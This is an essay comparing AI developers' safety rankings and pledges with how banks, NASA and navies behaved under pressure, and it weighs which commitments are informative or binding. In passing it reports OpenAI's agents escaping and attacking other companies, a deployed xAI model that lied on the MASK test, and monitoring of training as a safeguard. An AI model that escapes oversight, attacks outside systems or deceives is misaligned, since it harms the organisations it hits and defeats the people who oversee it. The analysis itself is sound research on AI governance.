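The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies' safety practices since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence available by 3 June. They read public documents and the companies' survey answers, and graded against an absolute standard, so every company could have failed.

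The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on 7 July. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributed the same finding to a "new third-party review" that day. That review was almost certainly the Index, so the two reports are one piece of evidence.

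These four companies also had the four highest grades, but some of the lower-graded companies, such as DeepSeek, had no published safety framework to weaken. The same four had once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. When companies loosen their rules together, their ranking can stay the same even though they have all become less careful.

The table compares the five American companies in the Index. The positions for Winter 2025 come from Fortune (2025).

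| Company | White House study, end of 2024 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% (2nd of 16) | C+ (1st of 8) | C+ (1st of 9) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% (1st) | C+ (2nd) | C (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (3rd, as Google) | C (3rd) | C (3rd) |
| Meta | 66.7% (joint 5th) | D (6th) | D+ (4th) |
| xAI | Did not sign | D (4th) | F (7th) |

The same three companies lead in both studies. Anthropic and OpenAI change places, but this probably means nothing, because they were only one point apart in the first study, and its two scorers had initially disagreed by about seven points per company on average.

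The order below the top three was much less stable. In Winter 2025 it was xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. By the following summer it was Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, with the newcomer Mistral last. The five companies in both lists form ten pairs, of which five kept their order and five reversed it, so the winter ranking was no better than a coin toss for predicting which company in a pair would rank higher in the summer.

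Meta rose partly because it published a more detailed safety framework. It rose further than the table shows, because it failed outright in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Yet by the end of that year it had earned two thirds of the points in the White House study, so how careful a company looks depends heavily on what the assessors choose to measure.

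The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breach of the company's danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. xAI's fall is a reason not to rely on a middling rank, because a company with few people and procedures devoted to safety has little to slow its decline.

Google DeepMind kept its third place and its C. But the reviewers couldn't tell which body inside the company could halt a release without executives' agreement, and they urged the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing. The unchanged grade reflects both that retreat and improvements elsewhere, such as new coverage of misalignment in the company's safety framework.

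Between the two editions, four of the eight companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. The institute had added indicators for military use and for how companies respond to serious incidents, so some grades may have fallen because the test changed.

### How often rankings match by chance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished in the same order in both editions of the Index, but this is weak evidence that their ranking is stable. Three developers can finish in only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

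The five American companies kept the same order relative to each other, except that Meta overtook xAI. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those orders either match the first ranking or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. A match at least this close would therefore happen by chance one time in 24.

There is better evidence that the same group stays in the lead. There are 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight, so the same three would lead both editions by chance only one time in 56. But people who notice a pattern after seeing the results could have noticed many others, so finding any one is less surprising.

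The rankings aren't independent, although all of these calculations assume they are. The institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from its previous edition, and its reviewers could look up the earlier grades. A company could earn credit in both editions for a safety framework it published in 2025. The White House study used different judges, but they also read frameworks, model reports and company blog posts. A company that writes unusually good documents could do well in every ranking without being unusually careful.

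Suppose two judges know nothing about how careful five companies are. Half the time, both rank the companies by how much they publish, and the other half they guess independently. Their rankings will match perfectly just over half the time, compared with one time in 120 if they always guessed. Adding more companies would barely lower the match rate, because the judges would still agree whenever they both ranked by amount published.

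The survey could have a similar effect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it in 2026, and they took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions about safety. But a company's answers also give the reviewers more evidence in its favour, and taking part is one of the indicators.

A better test would compare an old ranking with something developers later had to give up. The slowdowns of 2026, which came after the Index stopped collecting evidence, are an obvious candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked companies, both slowed down. But OpenAI halted training after its own agents escaped and attacked other companies, so a lower-ranked rival that kept going might have had less reason to stop. To compare how careful developers are, we would need to see several of them respond to roughly the same danger.

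### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suits it, while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

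The number of signatures is a poor guide to how dangerous Anthropic is, because people signed for different reasons. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the signatories include accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, as well as safety researchers. The word "quietly" also unfairly describes Anthropic's biggest retreat, the withdrawal of its pledge to pause, which the company announced and explained at length. The word better fits some of the smaller changes of 2025.

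Some of the signatories had helped to produce the ranking that Anthropic leads. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, both signed, as did David Krueger, one of the Index's seven reviewers. The Index put Anthropic first with a C+, but gave it only a D+ in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. In that category, OpenAI also got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. Someone could accept all these grades and still think nobody should trust Anthropic to build such AI. The signatories describe Anthropic's rivals as part of the same race, and they don't name a safer company.

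Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its warnings. They included dropping the pledge to pause, spending heavily on speeding up AI research, and agreeing to buy $500 billion worth of computing. In his reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei admitted some mistakes but defended the overall record. He argued that his "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, works far better if the company is at the frontier.

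He also listed choices that he says hurt Anthropic commercially, such as supporting California's Senate Bill 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and putting very strong biological safeguards on its models. Mowshowitz agrees that the company made substantial sacrifices but adds that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

Anthropic's own staff have raised concerns about the level of risk. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic responded by pointing to its safety tests and scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed Coxon's comments. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considers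 the risk from current models low. If he is roughly right, even the strongest safeguards in the industry are not enough to make the risk acceptable.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the Statement, discusses the defence that someone more careful should build the technology if others will build it anyway. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, writing as So8res), he says he isn't sure whether that is moral, but he is confident that anyone who does it has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

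The disagreement between Amodei and his critics depends largely on how Anthropic affects its rivals. Suppose that without Anthropic, the first company to build superintelligence would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's own chance would be 10%, and it has a one in three chance of getting there first. If its example lowers its rivals' risk to 13%, the overall risk falls to 12%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and raises their risk to 20%, the overall risk rises to almost 17%, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic. Anthropic would be the most careful developer in both cases, so we can't learn from a ranking of developers which case is closer to the truth.

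## How banks, NASA and navies behaved when pressure came

There are only a handful of AI developers, and they have had about a year of serious pressure, so we can't tell from their record alone how well conduct in calm periods predicts conduct in a crisis. Other organisations have longer histories. Hundreds of American banks went through two financial crises nine years apart. NASA lost two space shuttles in seventeen years. Several navies entered the Second World War having promised to limit how they used submarines. None faced quite the same choices as AI developers, but we can compare how they behaved before and after the pressure came.

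### Banks in two crises

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors who had lost money there sold other assets to raise cash, prices fell around the world, and Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost about half their market value in two months. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examines whether the banks that suffered most in 1998 did better or worse than others in the crisis that began in 2007. They might have done better if their losses had made them more cautious. Lehman Brothers, which had the same chief executive in both crises, went bankrupt in September 2008, the same year he said "We learned a ton in '98".

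The study covered 347 American banks and similar firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006. The researchers compared how far each firm's shares fell between 3 August 1998 and their lowest point that year, 26% on average, with the yearly return on the same shares from July 2007 to December 2008, which averaged a loss of 31%. Each extra percentage point lost in 1998 went with an extra loss of 0.66 points a year in the later crisis, so a bank whose 1998 result was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse than another's did about 8 points a year worse. After adjustment for size, debt and several other characteristics, the gap was still about 6 points, nearly as large as the 7 points that went with a one-standard-deviation difference in leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to the value of its shares.

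Low returns in 1998 also predicted failure. Twenty-six of the banks (7.5%) failed by the end of 2009, and a bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation lower was about 5 percentage points more likely to fail.

These effects are large, but they would have left an investor with plenty of uncertainty. Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises, compared with about 39 if the two crises had been unrelated. So a bank in the worst third in 1998 had a 44% chance of being there again, compared with 33% by luck. The link also came mostly from the worst performers. Banks in the bottom fifth in 1998 did 23 points worse in the later crisis than banks in the top fifth, but the three groups in between did not differ clearly from the top. Among the smaller half of the banks, performance in 1998 did not predict performance in the later crisis.

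The persistence did not seem to come from individual leaders. About 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, and the link between performance in the two crises was no stronger or weaker at those banks. The banks that did badly in both crises had grown 70% faster than the rest in the three years before 2007, and 45% faster before 1998. Their leverage was about 30% higher before both crises. In 2006, debt due within a year made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at the other banks. Lenders can quickly refuse to renew such debt.

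The version of the study published in December 2012 attributes the pattern to a lasting risk culture, a lasting business model, or both, according to Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012). This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Accounting for growth before the crisis weakened the link between banks' performance in 1998 and in the crisis by only a quarter, and accounting for short-term debt didn't weaken it at all. Something else about these banks also persisted, and the researchers couldn't identify it.

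The study shows that conduct in one crisis predicts results in another. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also made a comparison more relevant here, using data from 1997, a calm period, to predict how banks would do in the crisis of 2007. Returns in 1997 had no predictive value, but leverage and rapid growth, both visible in a bank's accounts while times were good, helped identify the banks that did badly. Similarly, outsiders may learn more about an AI developer's safety from how it trains and monitors its models than from a year without incidents.

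But share prices are an imperfect measure of how careful a bank is. A bank may have become more cautious after 1998 and bought mortgage securities because they looked safe. Fahlenbrach and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but the banks that did badly in both crises had riskier financing, which suggests they hadn't changed much.

### Risk officers with and without power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied something closer to an AI developer's safety team. They read the public filings of 72 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They recorded six facts about each company:

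- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average one

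They combined these facts into an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. These banks also had lower "tail risk", meaning the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk.

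The same difference in scores went with higher profits relative to assets, by 89% of the average for those two years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on such figures, because they come from simple comparisons between banks in unusual years. The effect on tail risk over the whole period from 1995 to 2010 is a better guide, and it is real but not enormous. The average loss on the worst days was 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher would lower that to about 4.4% in comparisons between different banks, or about 4.1% in comparisons of the same bank across years.

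A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer doesn't cause the lower risk. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than others over the following decade and didn't strengthen it any faster, as we would expect if each bank had a fixed attitude to risk.

But a fixed attitude can't explain why the same bank had lower tail risk after its risk management improved, though a changing one could. A frightened board might strengthen the bank's controls and sell its riskiest assets in the same month. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, and got similar results. This method works only if the changes at those other banks had no effect on the bank's risk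 except through its own controls, which is reasonable but impossible to prove. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations are partly right.

The index was useful for predicting which banks would cope best, whichever explanation was true. The explanation matters much more to a government that wants to make careless companies safer, because forcing a reckless company to hire a risk officer will achieve little if cautious leaders cause both the controls and the low risk.

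One measure in the index, whether a bank had a chief risk officer, stopped distinguishing careful banks from careless ones, because the share of banks with one rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008. The officer's rank and pay still distinguished them. Similarly, having a safety framework no longer distinguishes leading AI developers from one another, because nearly all of them now have one.

Investors gave banks little reason to keep strong risk controls in ordinary years. Banks that scored higher on those controls had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in the other years of the study.

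### A pledge seven months before the pandemic

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The leaders of 181 companies signed it and committed to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Seven months later the covid-19 pandemic closed workplaces across the country, and companies had to decide whom to keep paying.

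The statement created no enforceable duties, so it is a good test of whether promises that are easy to make predict behaviour. The first findings were discouraging. *COVID-19 and Inequality* (2020), by KKS Advisors and TCP, compared signatories with other large companies. According to Good Morning America, it concluded that signatories had not outperformed their peers in more than a dozen categories, including job security, labour practices and employee safety. Murphy, who co-wrote the report, told BRINK that signing was associated with slightly worse performance on the pandemic and slightly better on inequality. Tyler Wry of the Wharton School found that signatories were more likely than other big companies to lay off staff in the pandemic's early months, according to Penn Today.

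JUST Capital, a non-profit that ranks companies by how they treat workers and others, found more to praise. It found that 71% of signatories had announced cash donations for pandemic relief, 1.7 times the rate among their peers. Signatories were also 1.8 times as likely to disclose special arrangements for customers. But these figures count announcements, and companies that like to sign public statements probably also like to announce donations. A company can also give money to a food bank and lay off workers in the same week. JUST Capital's reply to the KKS report, *Have Business Roundtable Companies Really Underperformed on Stakeholder Promises This Year?*, stressed how hard it is to reach a definite verdict on questions like this.

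Two academic studies with more data also disagree. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted to resemble them in size, industry and other respects. It used government records of federal violations that led to penalties of more than $5,000. In 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than similar companies to have a violation in a given year. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental violations. Signatories did not improve relative to the other companies after signing. They also spent about 4.4 times as much on lobbying.

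Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used the data company Refinitiv's ratings of how companies treat their workforce, communities and the environment. Signatories had higher workforce scores than non-signatories in 2019, and the gap was almost as wide in 2021. Signing also seemed to predict a further rise in workforce scores between those years, but this result was not robust.

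They also looked at a later crisis, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than other companies to end their business in Russia. The difference is small, and the comparison adjusts for size, debt and industry but not for how much business a company had in Russia.

Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing was a costly signal. A chief executive who signs and then treats workers badly risks public shame. Those who never meant to keep the promise run that risk more often, so they should be a little less willing to sign, which makes the signature "an informative, if fuzzy, signal". The argument holds only if people notice the breach and care about it.

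The two studies disagree less about the facts than it seems. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories got better ratings, but they think such ratings mostly reward companies for publishing a lot about themselves, and they trust records of legal violations more. Those records are imperfect too, because inspectors miss some violations and a fine for a missing guardrail is weak evidence of how a company treats staff in a pandemic. But they do measure what companies did, and the signatories' records were worse. The pledge seems to have been at best a weak guide to conduct.

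How companies had actually treated their workers was a better predictor. *Financial Flexibility and Corporate Employment* (Lester, Rouen and Williams, 2020) followed announcements by 350 of America's largest employers from March to May 2020. About 28% of the companies laid off staff or furloughed them (sent them home, usually without pay). The paper sorted the companies by how much cash they had and by an index of their earlier policies on matters such as wages, benefits, training and safety.

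Among cash-rich companies, those that had treated workers better than average before the pandemic were 29 percentage points less likely to cut staff and 11 points more likely to raise pay. Cash-rich companies with poor records made the deepest cuts and seem to have announced them soonest.

*Why Some Companies Stood by Workers When COVID-19 Battered Business* (Andrews, 2021) gives some reasons for caution about concluding from this that decent employers stay decent. Rehiring and retraining cost some companies more than others, so a company with highly trained staff may treat them well in good times and keep them in bad times out of the same self-interest. Lester also suggested that some apparently healthy companies had already needed to cut jobs and used the pandemic as an excuse. And the 29-point gap applies to companies that could afford to be generous. It doesn't show what a good employer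 does when keeping its staff might bankrupt it, which is closer to the position of an AI developer that believes it would lose the race if it paused.

### How NASA came to accept damage

Everyone knew when the banking and pandemic crises had started, but at NASA the precautions had weakened long before anybody recognised a crisis. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) traced how they weakened before the shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

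The shuttle's two booster rockets came in sections, and engineers sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber rings called O-rings. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned about a twentieth of an inch off one of them. Tests indicated that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, and each joint had a second ring behind the first. Engineers concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the next flights went well.

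When damage appeared again, they had a precedent for accepting it. Each time they found slightly worse damage, they analysed it, found a reason to tolerate it, and recorded the decision through the proper channels. Engineers came to expect damage that the original design had ruled out. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

She found that managers mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular account that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying until the rings would be at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, as they routinely did in such reviews, and the engineers couldn't show conclusively that cold caused the damage. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The procedure for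 questioning a launch was still working that night, but five years of accepting damage had changed what counted as a good enough reason to stop.

NASA's run of safe shuttle flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before it lost Challenger. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been one in 50 on every flight, there would still have been a 62% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record couldn't rule out a danger of that size. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights.

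After the accident NASA grounded the shuttles for over two and a half years, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The redesigned joint never caused another disaster, but the organisational reforms did not last as well. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more people, because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch.

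The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that much of the earlier pattern had returned. The shuttle's designers had required that no debris strike it, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of its wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board also found that NASA had never made its safety organisation properly independent, as safety staff depended for money on the programme they were supposed to check.

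Schedule pressure had returned too. Managers had committed to finishing the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and some staff received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

The two accidents suggest that a physical repair lasts longer than a reform that depends on people staying worried. They also show that keeping up routines can mean little, since NASA kept holding flight reviews, filling in forms and classifying hazards while it accepted worse and worse results.

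### Submarines, bombers and gas

Navies faced a more direct conflict between keeping a promise and gaining an advantage. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in good conditions close to land or another ship. Germany accepted the same rules in 1936. The rules were clear but very awkward for submarines, which are slow, fragile on the surface and too small to take on another ship's crew.

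The United States had more reason than most countries to respect these rules, since it had entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the head of the US Navy ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war.

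The US Navy dropped its promise to follow treaty limits on submarine warfare the same day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. But *"Execute against Japan"* (Holwitt, 2009) shows that American naval officers had been considering unrestricted submarine warfare well before the attack, because they knew Japan depended on imports by sea. Their private plans in the last months of peace were a better guide to what they would do than the treaty their country had signed.

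The American navy's leaders abandoned the rule in an afternoon, but they took much longer to change how their submarine crews fought. The crews had trained mainly to attack warships, and to do it cautiously. Many captains were slow to adapt after the order, and the navy replaced a large number of them in 1942.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas, all of which governments had tried to limit before the Second World War. He asked why some limits between Britain and Germany collapsed quickly while others lasted. He considered whether this depended on the strength of the international rules, the military advantage each side could expect, or the culture of each armed service, meaning its beliefs about the right way to fight and the plans, equipment and training that followed from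 them.

| Kind of warfare | Rule before the war | What the services had prepared for | What happened between Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Clear treaty rules that both had accepted | The German submarine service planned to attack trade, while the British navy saw submarines as support for its fleet | Germany abandoned the rules step by step from 1939, and Britain was slower to do so |
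| Bombing of cities | Draft rules that never became a treaty | British bomber commanders believed in attacking the enemy's homeland, while the German air force trained more to support its army | Restraint lasted until 1940, and Britain was the first to start a sustained campaign against targets in the other's cities |
| Poison gas | A treaty of 1925 against using it | Neither army thought gas fitted its way of fighting | Neither side used it on the battlefield |

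The submarine limits were the most precise, but they were among the first to fail, so strong rules were not enough to make limits last. Legro concluded that the military services' own cultures best explained which limits held. A service whose plans centred on a forbidden method pressed its government to allow it, interpreted ambiguous events as enemy violations, and had the weapons ready. A service that disliked the method found reasons to wait even when using it might have helped.

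The American order fits this argument less well. The US Navy thought of itself as a battleship fleet and had not built its submarines to attack trade, yet it abandoned the limits at once. The opportunity to cut off Japan's imports seems to have mattered more than the service's traditions.

The main objection is that Britain and Germany may have refrained from dropping gas on each other's cities simply because each knew the other could retaliate in kind and feared that it would. The use of gas elsewhere supports this explanation. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate in kind.

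Legro replies that fear of retaliation should also have prevented the bombing of cities, since each side could bomb the other, but it didn't. British leaders also seriously considered using gas against a German invasion in 1940, despite the risk of reprisals. I think fear and military culture probably worked together. The use of gas in Ethiopia and China suggests that armies were willing to use it when it was safe for them, which is a serious problem for explanations based on culture alone. But when retaliation was possible, it helped that few generals were eager to argue that gas was worth the risk. Many argued that bombing was, and their governments eventually took the risk.

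### What AI developers share with these organisations

AI developers most resemble the armed services in having one central activity. Their staff, equipment and habits are all organised around training and releasing better models. Legro's argument therefore suggests that limits on training will be harder to keep than limits on less central activities. In 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on military use but gave up its pledge to pause, which fits this prediction. Research on threat rigidity also supports it.

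Developers share NASA's problem of learning from success. They release one model after another, minor things go wrong without causing a catastrophe, and they have to decide whether to worry. They also judge for themselves what is acceptable. OpenAI halted training after its agents escaped, which was a sharper response than NASA's to O-ring damage. But those escapes affected other organisations and quickly became public, while only specialists saw the burned rings. A closer parallel would be a small anomaly in a test known only to a developer's own staff, such as a monitor that misses slightly more each month.

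The comparison with banks is useful mainly because the banks had grown quickly on borrowed money and their risk officers varied in power. AI developers grow faster than any of those banks did, and outsiders could ask about their safety leads what they could ask about the banks' risk officers, including what rank they hold, whom they report to, and whether any board member understands their work. However, bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books and close it, and AI developers have no such regulator.

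There are also far fewer AI developers than banks. With 347 banks, researchers could detect a rise from 33% to 44% in a bank's chance of repeating a bad performance, but nobody could detect an effect that small among five or six companies. Most of the leading AI companies are also young, so their cultures may be less settled than those of navies whose officers had served for thirty years.

Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off the battlefield, but it has no close equivalent in AI development. A country attacked with gas would have known at once and could have struck back. A developer may never find out that a rival has trained a model with weak safeguards. If it does, it can weaken its own safeguards, but that would endanger both companies and everyone else.

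## What makes an early commitment informative or hard to abandon

If rivals can't punish a careless developer, outsiders need commitments that don't depend on rivals to enforce them. A commitment is informative if a developer that didn't mean it would be unlikely to make it, and binding if it makes retreating later harder or impossible. A company that gives up a large contract on principle reveals something about its leaders but stays free to act differently next year. A regulator with the power to close a company does bind it, but the company's obedience reveals almost nothing about its leaders.

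### How much an action reveals

Suppose 30% of developers would pause if their models became too dangerous. Almost any developer will publish a statement about the importance of safety, say 95% of those that would pause and 85% of those that wouldn't. Out of 1,000 developers, that is 285 of the 300 that would pause and 595 of the 700 that wouldn't. An outsider who reads the statement should think there is a 32% chance (285 out of 880) that the developer would pause, barely more than the original 30%.

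Suppose a developer does something that 80% of sincere developers would do but only 20% of the others would, such as giving a fifth of its chips to alignment researchers. Then 240 sincere developers and 140 others would do it, so the chance that this developer is sincere rises to 63%.

The ratio between the two percentages determines how much an outsider learns. It is about 1.1 for the statement and 4 for the action, so a developer would have to publish 13 such statements to be as convincing as one such action. The figure of 13 assumes that each statement is independent evidence, but a company with a good communications department would probably publish all 13 however it would behave in a crisis.

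When most developers make a gesture, its absence is more informative than its presence. Only 15 sincere developers and 105 others would publish nothing, so silence lowers the chance that a developer is sincere from 30% to 12.5%. But some sincere developers may stay silent because they refuse to promise what they might not do. If many do, fewer than 95% of sincere developers would publish, and silence would be weaker evidence of insincerity.

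An action is informative only if it is harder for an insincere developer to take than for a sincere one. Even an expensive action can fail this test. A $100 million advertising campaign about safety, for example, might win as many customers for an insincere company as for a sincere one. Giving up chips meets the condition fairly well, because a developer that plans to race needs them more than one that is prepared to stop.

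The table ranks some real actions from most to least informative about whether the company would pause. The ranking is rough because nobody can observe how many insincere developers would have done the same.

| Action | Why a developer unwilling to pause might do it anyway | What it reveals about pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal to lift its military limits | It attracted customers and admirers at rival companies | A fair amount about accepting losses, less about falling behind |
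| OpenAI's halt to insecure work on Astra | A second attack would have been disastrous for the company | A moderate amount |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Research continued and lawmakers were watching | A moderate amount |
| Anthropic's support for California's Senate Bill 53 | It already had a safety framework | A little |
| OpenAI's request for a stricter version of that law | It was already building the safeguards | A little |
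| Publishing a safety framework | Nearly every leading developer has one | Hardly anything |

OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for its Superalignment team was only an announcement, so it ranks near the bottom of early commitments in how informative or hard to abandon it was. It would have ranked near the top if the company had delivered the chips.

OpenAI's request for a stricter law shows that a commitment can be hard to abandon even if it reveals little about the developer's intentions. OpenAI lobbied against California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren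 Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, said the new rules could give OpenAI a "moat" because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. A developer that never intended to pause could easily have made this request, but if California agreed to it, OpenAI would have to keep monitoring its training even when that became inconvenient.

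### Handing the decision to somebody else

One way to make a promise binding is to let somebody with different aims decide whether to keep it. A government, for example, is tempted to let prices rise faster than people expect, because this briefly creates jobs. People anticipate this and demand higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. This is a standard case of time inconsistency. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that the country can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But the banker should also care about employment, because otherwise a sudden rise in oil prices could cause far more unemployment than the public would accept.

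The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety chief who cares more about preventing catastrophe than the shareholders do, but who still wants the company to release useful models. The safety chief would need the power to stop a training run, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. They would also need staff who report problems directly, and protection from being fired by the chief executive for refusing to give way.

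Legal authority may still not be enough, as OpenAI's board learned when most of the staff threatened to leave over its dismissal of Sam Altman. A safety chief who stops a training run needs engineers who will accept the decision and stay, whereas central bankers can raise interest rates without the consent of borrowers.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt at this kind of delegation. As the company described it in 2023, the Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who choose their own successors and would gradually gain the right to elect most of the board. Directors chosen this way should feel less pressure to put profit first. But the trustees don't decide whether to train a model, so their influence is indirect. A decision about a dangerous training run might take days, while replacing directors and persuading the new board to act could take months. Anthropic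 also let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This guards against trustees who behave badly, but it also lets the people who would lose most from a pause weaken the Trust to prevent one.

The trustees' newer power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could help them challenge the company's leaders, because trustees who depend on those leaders for information are unlikely to disagree with them. The trustees don't appear to have publicly opposed the leaders over a major decision, so nobody outside knows how the arrangement would work in a serious dispute.

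A company can also keep the power to overrule its safety chief but accept a penalty for using it. The economist Susanne Lohmann recommended this for central banks in 1992. In Canada's version, the finance minister can order the central bank to change its policy but has to publish the order. No minister has ever issued one. OpenAI's leaders could similarly be required to publish every case in which they reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. They could still quickly overrule a foolish recommendation, but they would have to defend the decision in public.

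Governments can obtain promises too, when a company needs something from them. OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated its plans for a year and a half. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". An official with legal powers can enforce a promise more easily than a disappointed employee can. But a promise to prioritize safety is hard to enforce until someone specifies what the company must do when safety and speed conflict.

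### Auditors and insurers

An auditor makes punishment more likely without making it harsher. Suppose breaking a rule saves a developer 60 units and outsiders would have a 25% chance of discovering the breach. The penalty would have to exceed 240 units to deter the developer. If an auditor raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty of just over 75 units would be enough.

To achieve this, the auditor needs access to unreleased models and internal records, freedom to report what it finds, and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. It also needs a demanding standard to audit against. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that audits achieve little if companies write the rules themselves. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks whether AI companies follow their safety policies. In American financial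 auditing, an independent board of accounting experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. AI has no comparable body, although Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the required outcomes and license private organisations to work out how to achieve them.

Even a precise rule is weak if nobody outside the company can enforce it. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

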